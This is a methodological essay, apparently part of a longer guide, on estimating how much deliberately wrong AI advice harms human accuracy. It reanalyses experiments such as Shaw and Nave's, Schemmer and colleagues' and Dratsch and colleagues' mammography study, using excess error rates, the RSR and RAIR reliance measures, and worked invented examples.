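The 14.3-point drop covers all trials on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, including those where the participant didn't consult it. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) wrongly says that the drop of about 15 points occurred when participants consulted the AI.

The chatbot probably raised the error rate more on trials where people consulted it than across all trials. If its availability made no difference when people didn't consult it, all 143 additional errors happened on the 528 trials where they did, an increase of about 27 percentage points (143/528).

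Comparing people who consulted the chatbot with people who didn't could be misleading, because the two groups may have differed to begin with. Shaw and Nave found that participants who trusted AI more used the chatbot more, and those who enjoyed thinking hard used it less. Heavy users might therefore have done worse even without it. The 27-point estimate starts from the difference between two randomly assigned groups, so it doesn't assume that users and non-users are equally able.

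The comparison assumes that the chatbot had no effect on people when they didn't use it. This could be wrong if people put less effort into every problem because help was available, or if an earlier conversation influenced a later answer.

Shaw and Nave's second study offers some reassurance that having a chatbot available doesn't make people try less on their own. Participants had a chatbot for all but one randomly placed problem. Among participants without a time limit, those who used the chatbot at most once were right on 51.5% of the problems where they had access to it. Accuracy on the problem without the chatbot, averaged over everyone, was 46.9%, and the difference was not statistically significant. But people who rarely used the chatbot may have been better at the problems to start with, which could hide a small loss of effort.

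Participants who used the chatbot at least twice were right on 20.4% of the problems where it was set to be wrong. That is 26.5 points below the 46.9% baseline, almost the same as the estimate from the first study. The match is partly luck, since the baseline includes people who rarely used the chatbot, and even frequent users didn't consult it every time.

The 27 points apply only to trials on which people chose to ask the AI. If the wrong answer had appeared automatically, people who felt no need for help would also have seen it, and they might have been less likely to follow it.

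### Do incentives reduce the harm?

Using the excess error rate can change what an experiment appears to show. In their third study, Shaw and Nave gave some participants a bonus for each right answer and told them after every problem whether they had got it right. When they consulted the chatbot, these participants rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduced uncritical reliance on the AI.

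| | Without incentives and feedback | With incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when it was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Excess error rate | 11.7 points | 18.7 points |
| Net share of right answers lost | 28% | 29% |

The last row divides the excess error rate by accuracy without the chatbot. If nobody avoids an error, the result equals the switching rate from the earlier examples.

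Incentives and feedback made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, but they improved accuracy without the AI even more. By this measure, people lost about the same share of their right answers to wrong advice with or without incentives and feedback. The excess error rate rose from 11.7 to 18.7 points, but this could easily be chance, particularly because each person answered only one problem without the chatbot. Even so, there is no sign in the data that incentives and feedback reduced the net harm. A researcher who looked only at how often people rejected wrong advice would have missed this.

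### Little to lose on obscure questions

Marcoccia and colleagues asked people about film details, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. When no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with access to the mostly wrong AI advice answered 9.2% correctly, an excess error rate of 18.3 percentage points.

Marcoccia and colleagues conclude from the drop in right answers that the advice must have made some answers wrong that would otherwise have been right. This conclusion is sound, and the same reasoning gives the lower limit on induced errors.

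The excess error rate could not have been above 27.5 points, because people without the AI answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly. The practical limit was probably lower. The researchers prepared three AI answers for each of the six questions, and two of those 18 answers, a white football uniform and a green turtle, match answers they accepted as correct. Someone who copied every suggestion would therefore have scored about 11%, slightly more than the 9.2% that people with the AI scored, so the measured harm was about as large as it could be on these questions.

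So the excess error rates of 18.3 points here and 14.3 points in Shaw and Nave's first study are less alike than they look. The film advice reduced the number of right answers by 67%, compared with 31% for the reasoning problems. The same 67% reduction on questions that 90% of people could answer alone would produce an excess error rate of 60 points.

Some of those right answers may have been guesses. "Green" is a natural guess for a turtle, and one film is set in ancient Egypt, where a cat is a natural guess for a pet. When the researchers asked what vehicle a character drives, they accepted "a car" as well as the exact model. Someone who would have written "a car" but copied the AI's "Fiat 500" went from right to wrong without giving up anything they knew. Marcoccia and colleagues say that people abandoned answers "they knew, or could have reached", but "could have reached" is easier to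 support than "knew".

Three of their studies also provide a check on dividing by the share of trials on which people consulted the AI. Participants had to request the advice in two of them, and it appeared automatically in the third. The table covers participants with no money at stake.

| Study | How advice appeared | Without AI | With AI | Excess error rate | Questions with advice | Excess per question with advice |
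|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | On request | 27.6% | 10.0% | 17.6 points | 91% | 19.4 points |
| 3 | On request | 27.8% | 10.5% | 17.3 points | 88% | 19.7 points |
| 4 | Automatically | 27.1% | 7.2% | 19.9 points | 100% | 19.9 points |

The estimates from the first two studies are very close to the harm when everyone saw the advice. But participants asked for advice on about nine in ten questions, so the method had little to correct. This close match is therefore a weaker test of how well the method works for the reasoning problems, where people asked only about half the time.

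Money had a clearer effect here than incentives and feedback did in Shaw and Nave's study. With money at stake, the excess error rate was 16 points in the second study, 11 in the third and 13 in the fourth. In the third and fourth studies, accuracy without AI was almost the same with and without money, so the excess error rate was smaller with money because people did better when they had access to the wrong advice.

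### Does wrong-by-design advice rule out sensible delegation?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that "sensible delegation to a reliable tool" can't explain their results, because the AI was usually wrong. They are right that the participants didn't benefit from delegating. An experiment with a mostly accurate AI would have mixed the harm from its errors with the benefit of its right answers, which this design avoids.

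Whether delegating to the AI was sensible depends on what participants could expect, and they had no obvious way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. People working alone got only 27.5% right, so it made sense to use the AI's answers if participants thought it would get even a third right. That expectation was reasonable, since stronger models often answered most of these questions correctly.

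The same applies to how rarely people with AI access said "I don't know". With no money at stake, participants lost nothing by trying the AI's suggestion instead of declining to answer. With 10 cents to win or lose, answering made money on average if the chance of being right was above one half. A participant who believed that a chatbot gets most film questions right was sensible to answer, even though that belief was badly wrong for these questions.

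A few participants may have been able to detect a mistake. One suggestion wrongly named Monica Bellucci, instead of Paola Cortellesi, as the actress who played the driver, Monica. Anyone who had seen the film had a good reason to doubt the rest of that answer. For most other participants, the experiment is good evidence that the advice did harm, but not that following it was unreasonable.

### Smaller gains are not harm

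In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the researchers inferred overreliance from a difference in gains. They chose 122 questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence. Some participants saw the model's two most likely answers with brief explanations, and others saw neither.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 questions the AI got right | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
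| 76 questions the AI got wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points |

People who used the AI perfectly would produce the same pattern. Their accuracy would rise on the first set of questions, because they would accept right answers they couldn't have found alone, and stay the same on the second set, because they would ignore wrong answers.

The excess error rate on the questions the AI got wrong is −5.3 points, meaning people were more accurate with the AI than without it. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 12.7, so a large net harm is unlikely. There is also no strong evidence that the two gains differ. The gap is 12.1 points, but its 95% interval, estimated from the reported intervals, runs from about −2 to 26.

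As further evidence, the researchers report that 61% of participants adopted a suggestion when the AI was wrong. Those who did were right 22.0% of the time, compared with 28.9% for those who rejected the suggestions. But participants chose whether to adopt a suggestion, so those who rejected them may have done better because they knew more. Both groups were also right more often than people who saw no suggestions (19.3%).

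Two features of the design make harm harder to see. Participants saw two suggestions, so they could adopt the second and be right even when the model's main answer was wrong. The participants without suggestions were allowed to use the internet and other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. Their 19.3% is therefore not an unaided accuracy, and it may be higher or lower than what people would have scored without any AI.

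These results don't prove that the suggestions were harmless, because the suggestions may have hurt some people and helped others. Accuracy was 19.3% without the suggestions and 24.6% with them, so the suggestions could have caused errors in anywhere from 0% to 19.3% of trials.

### Looking at one case at a time

Averages can hide harm when wrong advice lowers accuracy on some cases and raises it on others. Here is an invented example with four cases:

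| Case | Without AI (p) | With wrong advice (q) | Excess error rate | Fewest induced errors | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 30% | 40% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 20% | 40% |
| C | 30% | 55% | −25 points | 0% | 30% |
| D | 20% | 45% | −25 points | 0% | 20% |
| Average of the four rows | 55% | 55% | 0 points | 12.5% | 32.5% |

The average accuracies alone give an excess error rate of zero and place induced errors between 0% and 45%. Applying the limits to each case and then averaging narrows this to between 12.5% and 32.5%. The advice therefore caused errors on at least one trial in eight, even though average accuracy didn't change. Kallus proves that splitting the data like this gives the tightest limits the available information allows. The method can also use other information about each trial, such as a participant's education.

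*Toward Human-AI Complementarity* contains a possible example of hidden harm. On 15 of the 191 questions in the full low-confidence set, most people were right without suggestions, but most were wrong after seeing two wrong suggestions. Eight of the 15 required looking up facts, and others required interpreting jokes or working through long logical expressions. Chance could explain many of these reversals, because each question had only about three answers per condition. If 40% of people get a question right whether or not they see suggestions, there is a 23% chance that most of three people will be right without them and most of another three will be wrong with them.

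The same problem affects the limits on induced errors. Suppose wrong advice has no effect on any case, and 40 people in each group answer each case with 60% accuracy. The difference between the groups will still vary by about 11 points from case to case. The lower limit counts negative differences as zero, so they don't cancel the positive ones, and the average shows about 4 points of harm that doesn't exist. Averaging raw differences is therefore unsafe unless each case has many answers.

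A mixed-effects model uses the data from all cases to estimate each one more reliably. It extends the Rasch model by adding the effect of the advice:

log-odds of a right answer = average + ability of the person − difficulty of the case + average effect of the advice + extra effect of the advice on this case

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The model pulls extreme estimates for individual cases towards the average, much like the shrinkage of norming scores. The last term shows whether harm is concentrated in certain cases. If the advice has an average effect of zero but a standard deviation of 1 between cases, some cases will show large losses. On a case that 60% of people like the average participant would get right alone, an effect one standard deviation below average lowers that to 36%, while an effect one standard deviation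 above raises it to 80%.

Many analyses ignore how much the effect of assistance varies between cases, or can't estimate it well. The models in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity* let questions differ in difficulty, but not in how much assistance changed people's accuracy. Shaw and Nave allowed for both kinds of variation where they could, but seven problems are too few to show reliably how much the effect varies. To find out in which cases assistance does harm, a designer needs dozens of cases, each with enough answers from people with and without the AI.

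Researchers also have to convert the model's results back into percentage points. Shaw and Nave report an odds ratio of 0.37 for wrong advice, meaning that it cut the odds of a right answer to 37% of what they would otherwise have been. A person with a 90% chance of solving a problem alone would drop to 77%, a loss of 13 points. Someone starting at 50% would lose 23 points, and someone starting at 10% would lose only 6. To get the excess error rate, researchers should use the model to predict accuracy with and without the wrong advice for every person and case, then average the differences.

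## Sorting trials by the person's own first answer

Recording each person's answer before they see the advice lets the experimenter sort error trials by whether that person was right at first. This comes much closer to identifying the people who gave up a right answer because of wrong advice, which comparing error rates can't do.

Statisticians call this kind of sorting stratification. A norming study can stratify only cases, for example by showing that 80% of people solve a particular case alone. Participants' first answers also show which of them solved it.

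### The eight combinations

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, compare the names researchers have given these combinations. The table uses two of the naming schemes they compare.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | By outcome | Schemmer and colleagues |
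|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Left out |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Left out |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Left out |
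| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Left out |

(In a third scheme, someone who corrects a mistake by following right advice shows "beneficial over-reliance", so it is worth checking a paper's definitions before comparing its figures with another's.)

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the last four rows because, in a two-option task, the person and the AI agree on these trials. If the person keeps the shared answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves. If they change it, they have followed neither the AI nor their own first answer, so Schemmer and colleagues doubt that "reliance" is the right word.

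Someone who made a mistake might have caught it on a second look if the AI hadn't agreed with them. The measures below leave these trials out, so they don't capture that kind of harm. They also don't capture cases where people avoid an error after seeing wrong advice. It is therefore best to publish all eight counts.

The remaining four rows give two measures. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers wrong advice, and relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers right advice:

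RSR = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

RAIR = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 report RAIR and 9 report RSR.

### A four-option example

With more than two options, a person can be wrong and still disagree with the AI's wrong advice. The table shows an invented example with 100 error trials and four options.

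| First answer | Trials | Final answer right | AI's wrong answer | Another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 45 | 13 | 2 |
| Wrong, same as the AI's | 16 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Wrong, different from the AI's | 24 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| All | 100 | 48 | 38 | 14 |

RSR uses only the top row, so it is 45/60, or 75%. The acceptance rate is 38%, but people gave up a right answer on only 13 of those 38 trials. On 15 they already had the AI's answer, and on 10 they swapped one wrong answer for another. People followed the AI on those 10 trials, but they had no right answer to give up, so RSR leaves them out.

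RSR also counts as failures the two people who switched from the right answer to a wrong one of their own, although they didn't follow the AI. An experimenter who wants to know how often people adopted the AI's answer should also report 13/60, or 22%.

Suppose there are also 100 trials with right advice. People get 30 of them wrong at first and correct 12 of those 30 after seeing the advice, so RAIR is 40%.

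Whether these rates are good enough depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people always keep answers that the AI agrees with, Schemmer and colleagues show that people with AI help beat the AI alone when:

RSR × (right first answers followed by wrong advice) > (1 − RAIR) × (wrong first answers followed by right advice)

In the example, the left side is 45 and the right side is 18, so people do better than the AI. If the AI were right on 180 of the 200 trials instead of 100, the same rates would give 9 on the left and about 32 on the right. People would then do better by accepting every AI answer, even though their RSR and RAIR haven't changed.

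### Resisting bad advice or just sticking to an answer

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people recruited through Prolific, one of whom they later excluded. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. They first classified each review on their own, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. Half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI's answer.

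The AI was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews each participant saw so that it was right on 8 and wrong on 8. Within each group of 8, they balanced genuine and deceptive reviews, and positive and negative ones. They did not select reviews by how difficult people found them, and they did not tell participants how accurate the AI was.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
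|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |

Highlighting raised RAIR, though the result was only just significant (p = 0.05). Highlighting had no clear effect on RSR. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that explanations can reduce underreliance without making people follow wrong advice more often.

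They also take the high RSR in the advice-only group as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants abandoned 28.1% of their right answers after wrong advice and corrected 29.6% of their wrong answers after right advice. Since they switched about equally often whether the AI was right or wrong, they were probably just reluctant to change their answers. With highlighted words, the figures were 30.5% and 38.9%, which suggests that people were somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong.

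A more recent experiment by Von Felten and colleagues shows even more clearly why RSR needs to be used alongside RAIR. They gave each participant two AI systems that diagnosed colds, influenza and dengue. They trained the first on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the second mostly on dengue cases, so the second diagnosed dengue too often. Participants saw 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each system.

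| | Balanced training data | Mostly dengue |
|---|---|---|
| RSR | 58% | 75% |
| RAIR | 55% | 12% |

The biased system looks safer on RSR alone, but participants rarely followed it even when it was right. They abandoned right answers after its wrong advice (25%) more often than they corrected wrong answers after its right advice (12%). With the balanced system, the figures were 42% and 55%. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that some people noticed the bias and stopped relying on the system altogether.

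### Does answering first change what people do?

Committing to an answer first, or the extra thought it takes, may help people resist wrong advice. RSR would then overstate how well they resist wrong advice when they see it from the start. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that attachment to first answers partly explains the low RAIR in their experiment. Li and colleagues note that making people think before they see the advice may reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

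Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) directly tested the order of human judgment and AI advice in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI also gave a rating, which contradicted the statements in the last case. About half of the participants made their own judgment first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed their judgment. The others saw the AI's rating before making their own judgment.

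| Share correct in the case with wrong advice | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| When making their own judgment | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| When confirming or changing the AI's rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

The top row shows the harm from seeing the wrong rating, since people who hadn't yet seen it were far more accurate than people who had. The bottom row shows whether judging first protected people from that harm. The 9-point difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from about 6 points worse to 25 points better.

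Among the 74 people who judged first, the number with the right answer fell from 49 to 32, so at least 17 gave up a right answer. Only 10 people in this group ended up with the AI's rating, so at least 7 of the 17 moved to "medium" instead. An acceptance rate would have missed them, but RSR includes them. RSR here was at most 32/49, or 65%.

The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, three of them with wrong advice. With the AI's rating on the screen, 31.3% of those who judged first got all three right, compared with 29.5% of those who saw the AI first. The share of people who accepted at least one wrong rating was also similar, at 21.1% and 24.2% respectively.

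These results suggest that answering first makes little difference, at least on this task. But in the meal experiment in *To Trust or to Think*, people who answered first followed wrong advice less often, so an experimenter can't assume that RSR applies to people who see the advice immediately. The experimenter can check this by randomly assigning some people to get the same advice straight away. If their final error rate on the error trials is similar to that of the people who answered first, answering first probably made little difference.

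People may also change their answers on a second look without any advice. A small group that answers twice without the AI would show how often this happens, so the experimenter doesn't attribute every change to the advice.

### Lucky guesses

A person can get the first answer right by guessing. Suppose 100 people face a two-option error trial and 80 are right at first. If everyone either knows the answer or guesses, the guessing correction implies that 60 people knew it and 40 guessed, 20 of them correctly. If 20 of the 80 switch after seeing the wrong advice, RSR is 75%.

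To find out how many of those 20 gave up something they knew, the experimenter needs to know how often guessers switch. RAIR can provide an estimate. On equally hard trials with right advice, everyone who was wrong at first must have been guessing, and guessers presumably can't tell right advice from wrong. If RAIR on those trials is 50%, about half of the lucky guessers should switch:

switches by lucky guessers = 20 × 50% = 10

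switches by people who knew the answer = 20 − 10 = 10

So people who knew the answer gave it up about 17% of the time (10 out of 60), not 25%. The other 10 switches still did harm, but they don't show that anyone gave up an answer they knew.

The correction has a large effect on Schemmer and colleagues' results. In the advice-only group, 55.5% of first answers were right, which suggests after the correction that only about 11% of answers came from knowledge. About five in six of the right answers people gave up would then have been lucky guesses. This estimate is rough because the 55.5% covers all the reviews, not just those with wrong advice. But it shows that the experiment can't establish how well people hold on to what they know.

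The correction also assumes that nobody firmly believes a wrong answer. Jones and colleagues' participants were often very confident and wrong, and such people are harder to persuade than guessers. RAIR would therefore understate how often guessers switch, so the correction would attribute too many switches to people who knew the answer.

Confidence ratings collected before people see the advice help separate these groups. The next table divides the same 100 people by whether they said they were sure.

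| | Sure | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| People | 52 | 48 |
| Right at first | 50 | 30 |
| Kept the right answer | 45 | 15 |
| RSR | 90% | 50% |

The overall RSR of 75% combines people who were sure of their first answer with people who weren't, and the two groups differed greatly. Of the 20 people who switched, 15 had been unsure, and many of them had probably guessed. The other 5 gave up right answers they had been sure of. Since 96% of the sure answers were right, these 5 switches are good evidence that the AI's advice led people to abandon something they knew. If only 60% had been right, confidence would have been a poor sign of knowledge.

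### Few qualifying trials per person

Only error trials where the person's first answer was right count towards RSR, so an individual's score may depend on very few trials. The table shows what happens with six error trials if a person's true RSR is 75%.

| | 50% no-aid accuracy | 85% no-aid accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of qualifying trials | 3 | 5.1 |
| Chance of having two or fewer | 34% | 0.6% |
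| Standard deviation of measured RSR | 27 points | 20 points |
| Chance that measured RSR is 100% | 44% | 24% |

The bottom two rows leave out people with no qualifying trials (1.6% of people at 50% accuracy), because RSR is undefined for them. Scoring them as zero would wrongly imply that they had given up right answers.

Easier cases help, but even at 85% accuracy, six error trials aren't enough to compare individuals. Bringing the standard deviation down to 10 points requires about 19 qualifying trials, which takes 22 error trials at 85% accuracy and 38 at 50%. Von Felten and colleagues used 60 trials per system partly because RSR and RAIR can't use all of them. A group average is much more precise. With 100 participants and six error trials each, chance on individual trials adds only 2 to 3 points of uncertainty.

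In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 people answered four-option logic questions in two batches of six. The AI was wrong on two questions per batch, so a participant's RSR for a batch could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The researchers divided participants by whether they had overestimated or underestimated their score on the first batch. Some participants then took a tutorial that showed them their mistakes. In this group, average RSR fell from 72% to 30% among those who had underestimated their score and rose from 29% to 52% among those who had overestimated it.

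He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial helped the second group but may have led the first to believe wrongly that they were better than the AI. But chance could explain much of the pattern. Someone who happens to give up a right answer on the first batch gets a lower score, and so is more likely to have overestimated it. The researchers had therefore partly sorted people by their luck on the same trials that determine RSR. Both groups would have moved back towards the average on the second batch even without a tutorial. The same comparison among participants who had no tutorial would show how much of the change was due to chance. In the full sample, the tutorial had no significant effect on RSR.

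### When conditions change who is right at first

Comparing RSR between two groups can be misleading if the groups don't give the same first answers. Suppose that without training, 60 of 100 people are right at first and 48 of them keep their answer after wrong advice, so RSR is 80%. Training raises the number who are right at first to 80. The original 60 behave as before, but the other 20 have only just learned the material, and half of them switch. In total, 58 of 80 keep their answer, and RSR falls to 72.5%.

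Nobody has become easier to persuade after training, and 10 more people end up with the right answer. RSR fell only because it now includes people whose knowledge is less secure, so the fall does not show that training made people more vulnerable to bad advice.

The bias can also go the other way. In von Felten and colleagues' experiment, people using the biased system became more likely to answer "dengue" before they saw its advice. If they did so and the system then wrongly diagnosed dengue, the trial didn't count towards RSR because their first answer was already wrong. This could have raised the biased system's RSR by excluding trials on which people had adopted its bias.

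The safest approach is to collect all first answers before participants encounter anything that differs between the groups. If that isn't possible, experimenters should check whether the groups' first answers are equally accurate, as they roughly were in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment. They should also compare final accuracy across all error trials, because random assignment makes that comparison fair even when the first answers differ.

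### Estimating the missing first answer

When the advice appears together with the case, there is no first answer to sort by. Tejeda and colleagues estimate it with a statistical model that works in three steps:

1. Use trials without the AI to estimate each person's ability and each case's difficulty, as in an item response model.
2. Predict how likely each person is to be right alone on each case they saw with the AI.
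3. Find the switching rate that best explains the final answers, given those predictions.

Suppose a person has a 70% chance of classifying an image correctly alone, and there are 16 options. If wrong answers are spread evenly, the person has a 2% chance of choosing the AI's wrong answer unaided (30% divided by 15). If people accept wrong advice on 30% of such trials, the switching rate s solves:

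30% = 2% + 98% × s

This gives a switching rate of about 29%. On about 20% of trials, then, people gave up a right answer (70% × 29%).

In the experiment, 60 people alternated between 48 trials with the AI and 16 without it. Each image had a median of 15 answers from people working alone. The model also estimated how the switching rate varied with the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and the AI's accuracy. Tejeda and colleagues found the same patterns when they observed switches directly in another 75 people who gave first answers, though the rates differed somewhat from the model's estimates.

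The model depends on several assumptions:

- People try as hard with the AI on the screen as they do without it.
- They form their own answer, then either keep it or switch to the AI's. Advice never prompts them to find a third answer, so wrong advice can't help anyone avoid an error.
- Wrong answers are spread evenly over the options. A tempting mistake that people and the AI share would look like reliance.
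- At a given level of confidence, people with a right answer switch as often as people with a wrong one.

The last assumption is the most worrying for estimating RSR. Someone with the right answer may be better at spotting a flaw in the AI's answer, even if they feel no more confident than someone who is wrong. The model would then overestimate how many right answers people give up. The similarity between the two groups' switching patterns doesn't rule this out, because the published comparison combines people who were right at first with people who were wrong.

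Another limitation is that people may use advice in very different ways. *Mix and Match* addresses this by treating the population as a mixture of types of decision-maker who each use the AI differently. Researchers then have to assume that these types describe people's behaviour well.

Principal stratification, a method from causal inference, treats the aided participants who would have been right alone as a hidden group. A randomly assigned no-aid group shows how large that group is. The method needs no model of how people make decisions.

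In the earlier example with 60% accuracy alone and 45% with wrong advice, the limits on induced errors mean that the advice harmed between 25% and 92% of this group. The share is 25% only if wrong advice never helps anyone avoid an error.

Splitting participants by information collected before the advice can narrow the range, just as splitting the results by case does. Suppose a practice test divides them into two equal groups:

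| | Right alone | Right with wrong advice | Fewest induced errors | Most, if being right alone doesn't hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 90% | 75% | 15% | 22.5% |
| Low scorers | 30% | 15% | 15% | 25.5% |
| Average | 60% | 45% | 15% | 24% |

Without the practice test, the upper limit under the same assumption would be 33%. With the test, it is 24%, so between 25% and 40% of the people who would have been right alone answered wrongly after seeing the advice. The assumption now has to hold within each group of people with similar practice scores. In each group, those who would have solved the case alone must be at least as likely as the others to get it right after seeing the wrong advice.

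## Checking clinical studies of wrong AI advice

Published clinical studies often describe the effect of wrong AI advice as a single fall in accuracy. Four questions help a reader judge how much of that fall the advice could have caused:

1. Did the researchers measure clinicians without the AI?
2. Did they do so on the same cases that came with wrong advice?
3. Could unaided clinicians solve those cases?
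4. What starting point did the researchers use for the reported drop?

The last question matters because "accuracy fell to 20%" can mean a fall from unaided accuracy or from accuracy on other cases where the AI was right.

### A 60-point gap without unaided readings

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

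| Radiologists | Average mammography experience | Correct with right suggestion | Correct with wrong suggestion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| 5 very experienced | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The experiment had no unaided condition, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. Without unaided readings, the experiment can't show that the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were as easy for these radiologists as the other 28.

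Even so, people usually describe the gap as a decline. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) writes that accuracy among inexperienced readers "fell" from 79.7% to 19.8%. But 79.7% is their accuracy on different mammograms, where the AI's suggestions were correct, so it doesn't show how accurate they would have been on the 12 error cases without AI advice.

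The gap has three parts:

gap = help from right advice + difference in difficulty + harm from wrong advice

Help is accuracy with right advice minus unaided accuracy on the same cases. The difference in difficulty is unaided accuracy on the cases with right advice minus unaided accuracy on the cases with wrong advice. Harm is the excess error rate. The next table shows three invented sets of unaided scores that would all produce the 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists.

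| Unaided, right-advice cases | Unaided, wrong-advice cases | Help | Difficulty | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 10 points | 0 points | 50 points |
| 50% | 50% | 30 points | 0 points | 30 points |
| 70% | 40% | 10 points | 30 points | 20 points |

The wrong suggestions still very likely did some harm. If they did none, inexperienced radiologists would have gotten only about 20% of the 12 mammograms right on their own. The mammograms weren't impossible, since very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of them correctly despite the wrong suggestions. But we can't tell from the experiment whether the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 20 points or 50.

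The study also can't show that experience protects people from bad advice. Very experienced radiologists did much better than beginners on the same 12 mammograms, but that may be because they knew more. The two groups scored similarly when the suggestions were right, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because the suggestions could have raised the beginners' scores to the experts' level.

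Sánchez credits the experiment with "strong internal validity", partly because it compares each radiologist with themselves. That comparison removes differences between radiologists, but not differences between mammograms. (Sánchez does class the finding as a "signal", the review's label for results from single or weaker studies, and notes that the AI was simulated and wrong far more often than real systems.)

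Rotating right and wrong suggestions across the mammograms would have removed the difference in difficulty, but the remaining gap would still have combined the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Sánchez describes a trial with a similar comparison, in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases with a language model. For three of the cases, one group received suggestions with deliberate errors and the other received the model's unmodified suggestions. Physicians who received the errors reasoned less accurately, even though all 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Because the trial had no unaided group, this result could partly reflect the good advice they missed.

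Records from ordinary practice can also lack a comparison with doctors working unaided. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined software that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs) in Swedish primary care. The software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, two heart rhythm disorders, in 89 patients. Doctors left 36 of the errors uncorrected, and 12 patients received inappropriate blood-thinning treatment as a result. However, some of the doctors might have misread the same ECGs without the software.

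### Radiographers before and after AI feedback

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) recorded answers before and after AI feedback. They recruited 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, and gave each three X-ray examinations from a set of 21. Participants first judged an image alone, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI. After viewing all the images in an examination, they saw the AI's diagnosis. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

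| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before any feedback | 49.2% | 62.3% |
| After all feedback | 62.6% | 57.5% |
| Change | +13.4 points | −4.8 points |

In several experiments described earlier, the AI made mistakes on cases that people also found harder. Here it made them on easier cases, so a reader can't assume that the cases an AI gets wrong are harder for people, or that they are easier.

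In the study by Rainey and colleagues, AI feedback helped by 13.4 points when it was right and did 4.8 points of harm when it was wrong. The examinations with wrong feedback were 13.1 points easier, so the final answers alone would have shown a gap of only 5.1 points between right and wrong feedback (13.4 − 13.1 + 4.8 = 5.1) and made the AI look almost irrelevant.

The 4.8-point drop may understate the harm. The answers before feedback were about single images, while the final answers were about whole examinations of two or more images, and seeing more images could have improved the final answers. The researchers also asked participants for a diagnosis after they had seen all the images but before they saw the AI's diagnosis. Those answers would have been a better starting point for measuring the effect of the AI's diagnosis, but the researchers left them out of the analysis.

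The heatmap comparison avoids this problem because participants judged the same image immediately before and after seeing the heatmap. When the AI was wrong, accuracy dropped after the heatmap by 3.5 points overall and by 5.7 points among students, although some participants might have changed their answers on a second look even without it.

The larger drop among students should be interpreted cautiously. After all feedback, their accuracy was 9.6 percentage points lower when the AI was wrong, compared with 4.3 points for qualified radiographers. But the students gave only 53 final answers on those examinations, and the radiographers 39. The published percentages also appear to give each examination equal weight. If every answer is weighted equally instead, the students' accuracy fell by about 6 points, from 55% (81 of 146) to 49% (26 of 53).

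Participants also had limited accuracy to lose, since without AI they were right only 62.3% of the time on yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%. The viewing conditions probably lowered their accuracy, as 43% of participants used a mobile phone and only 3% used a proper diagnostic display.

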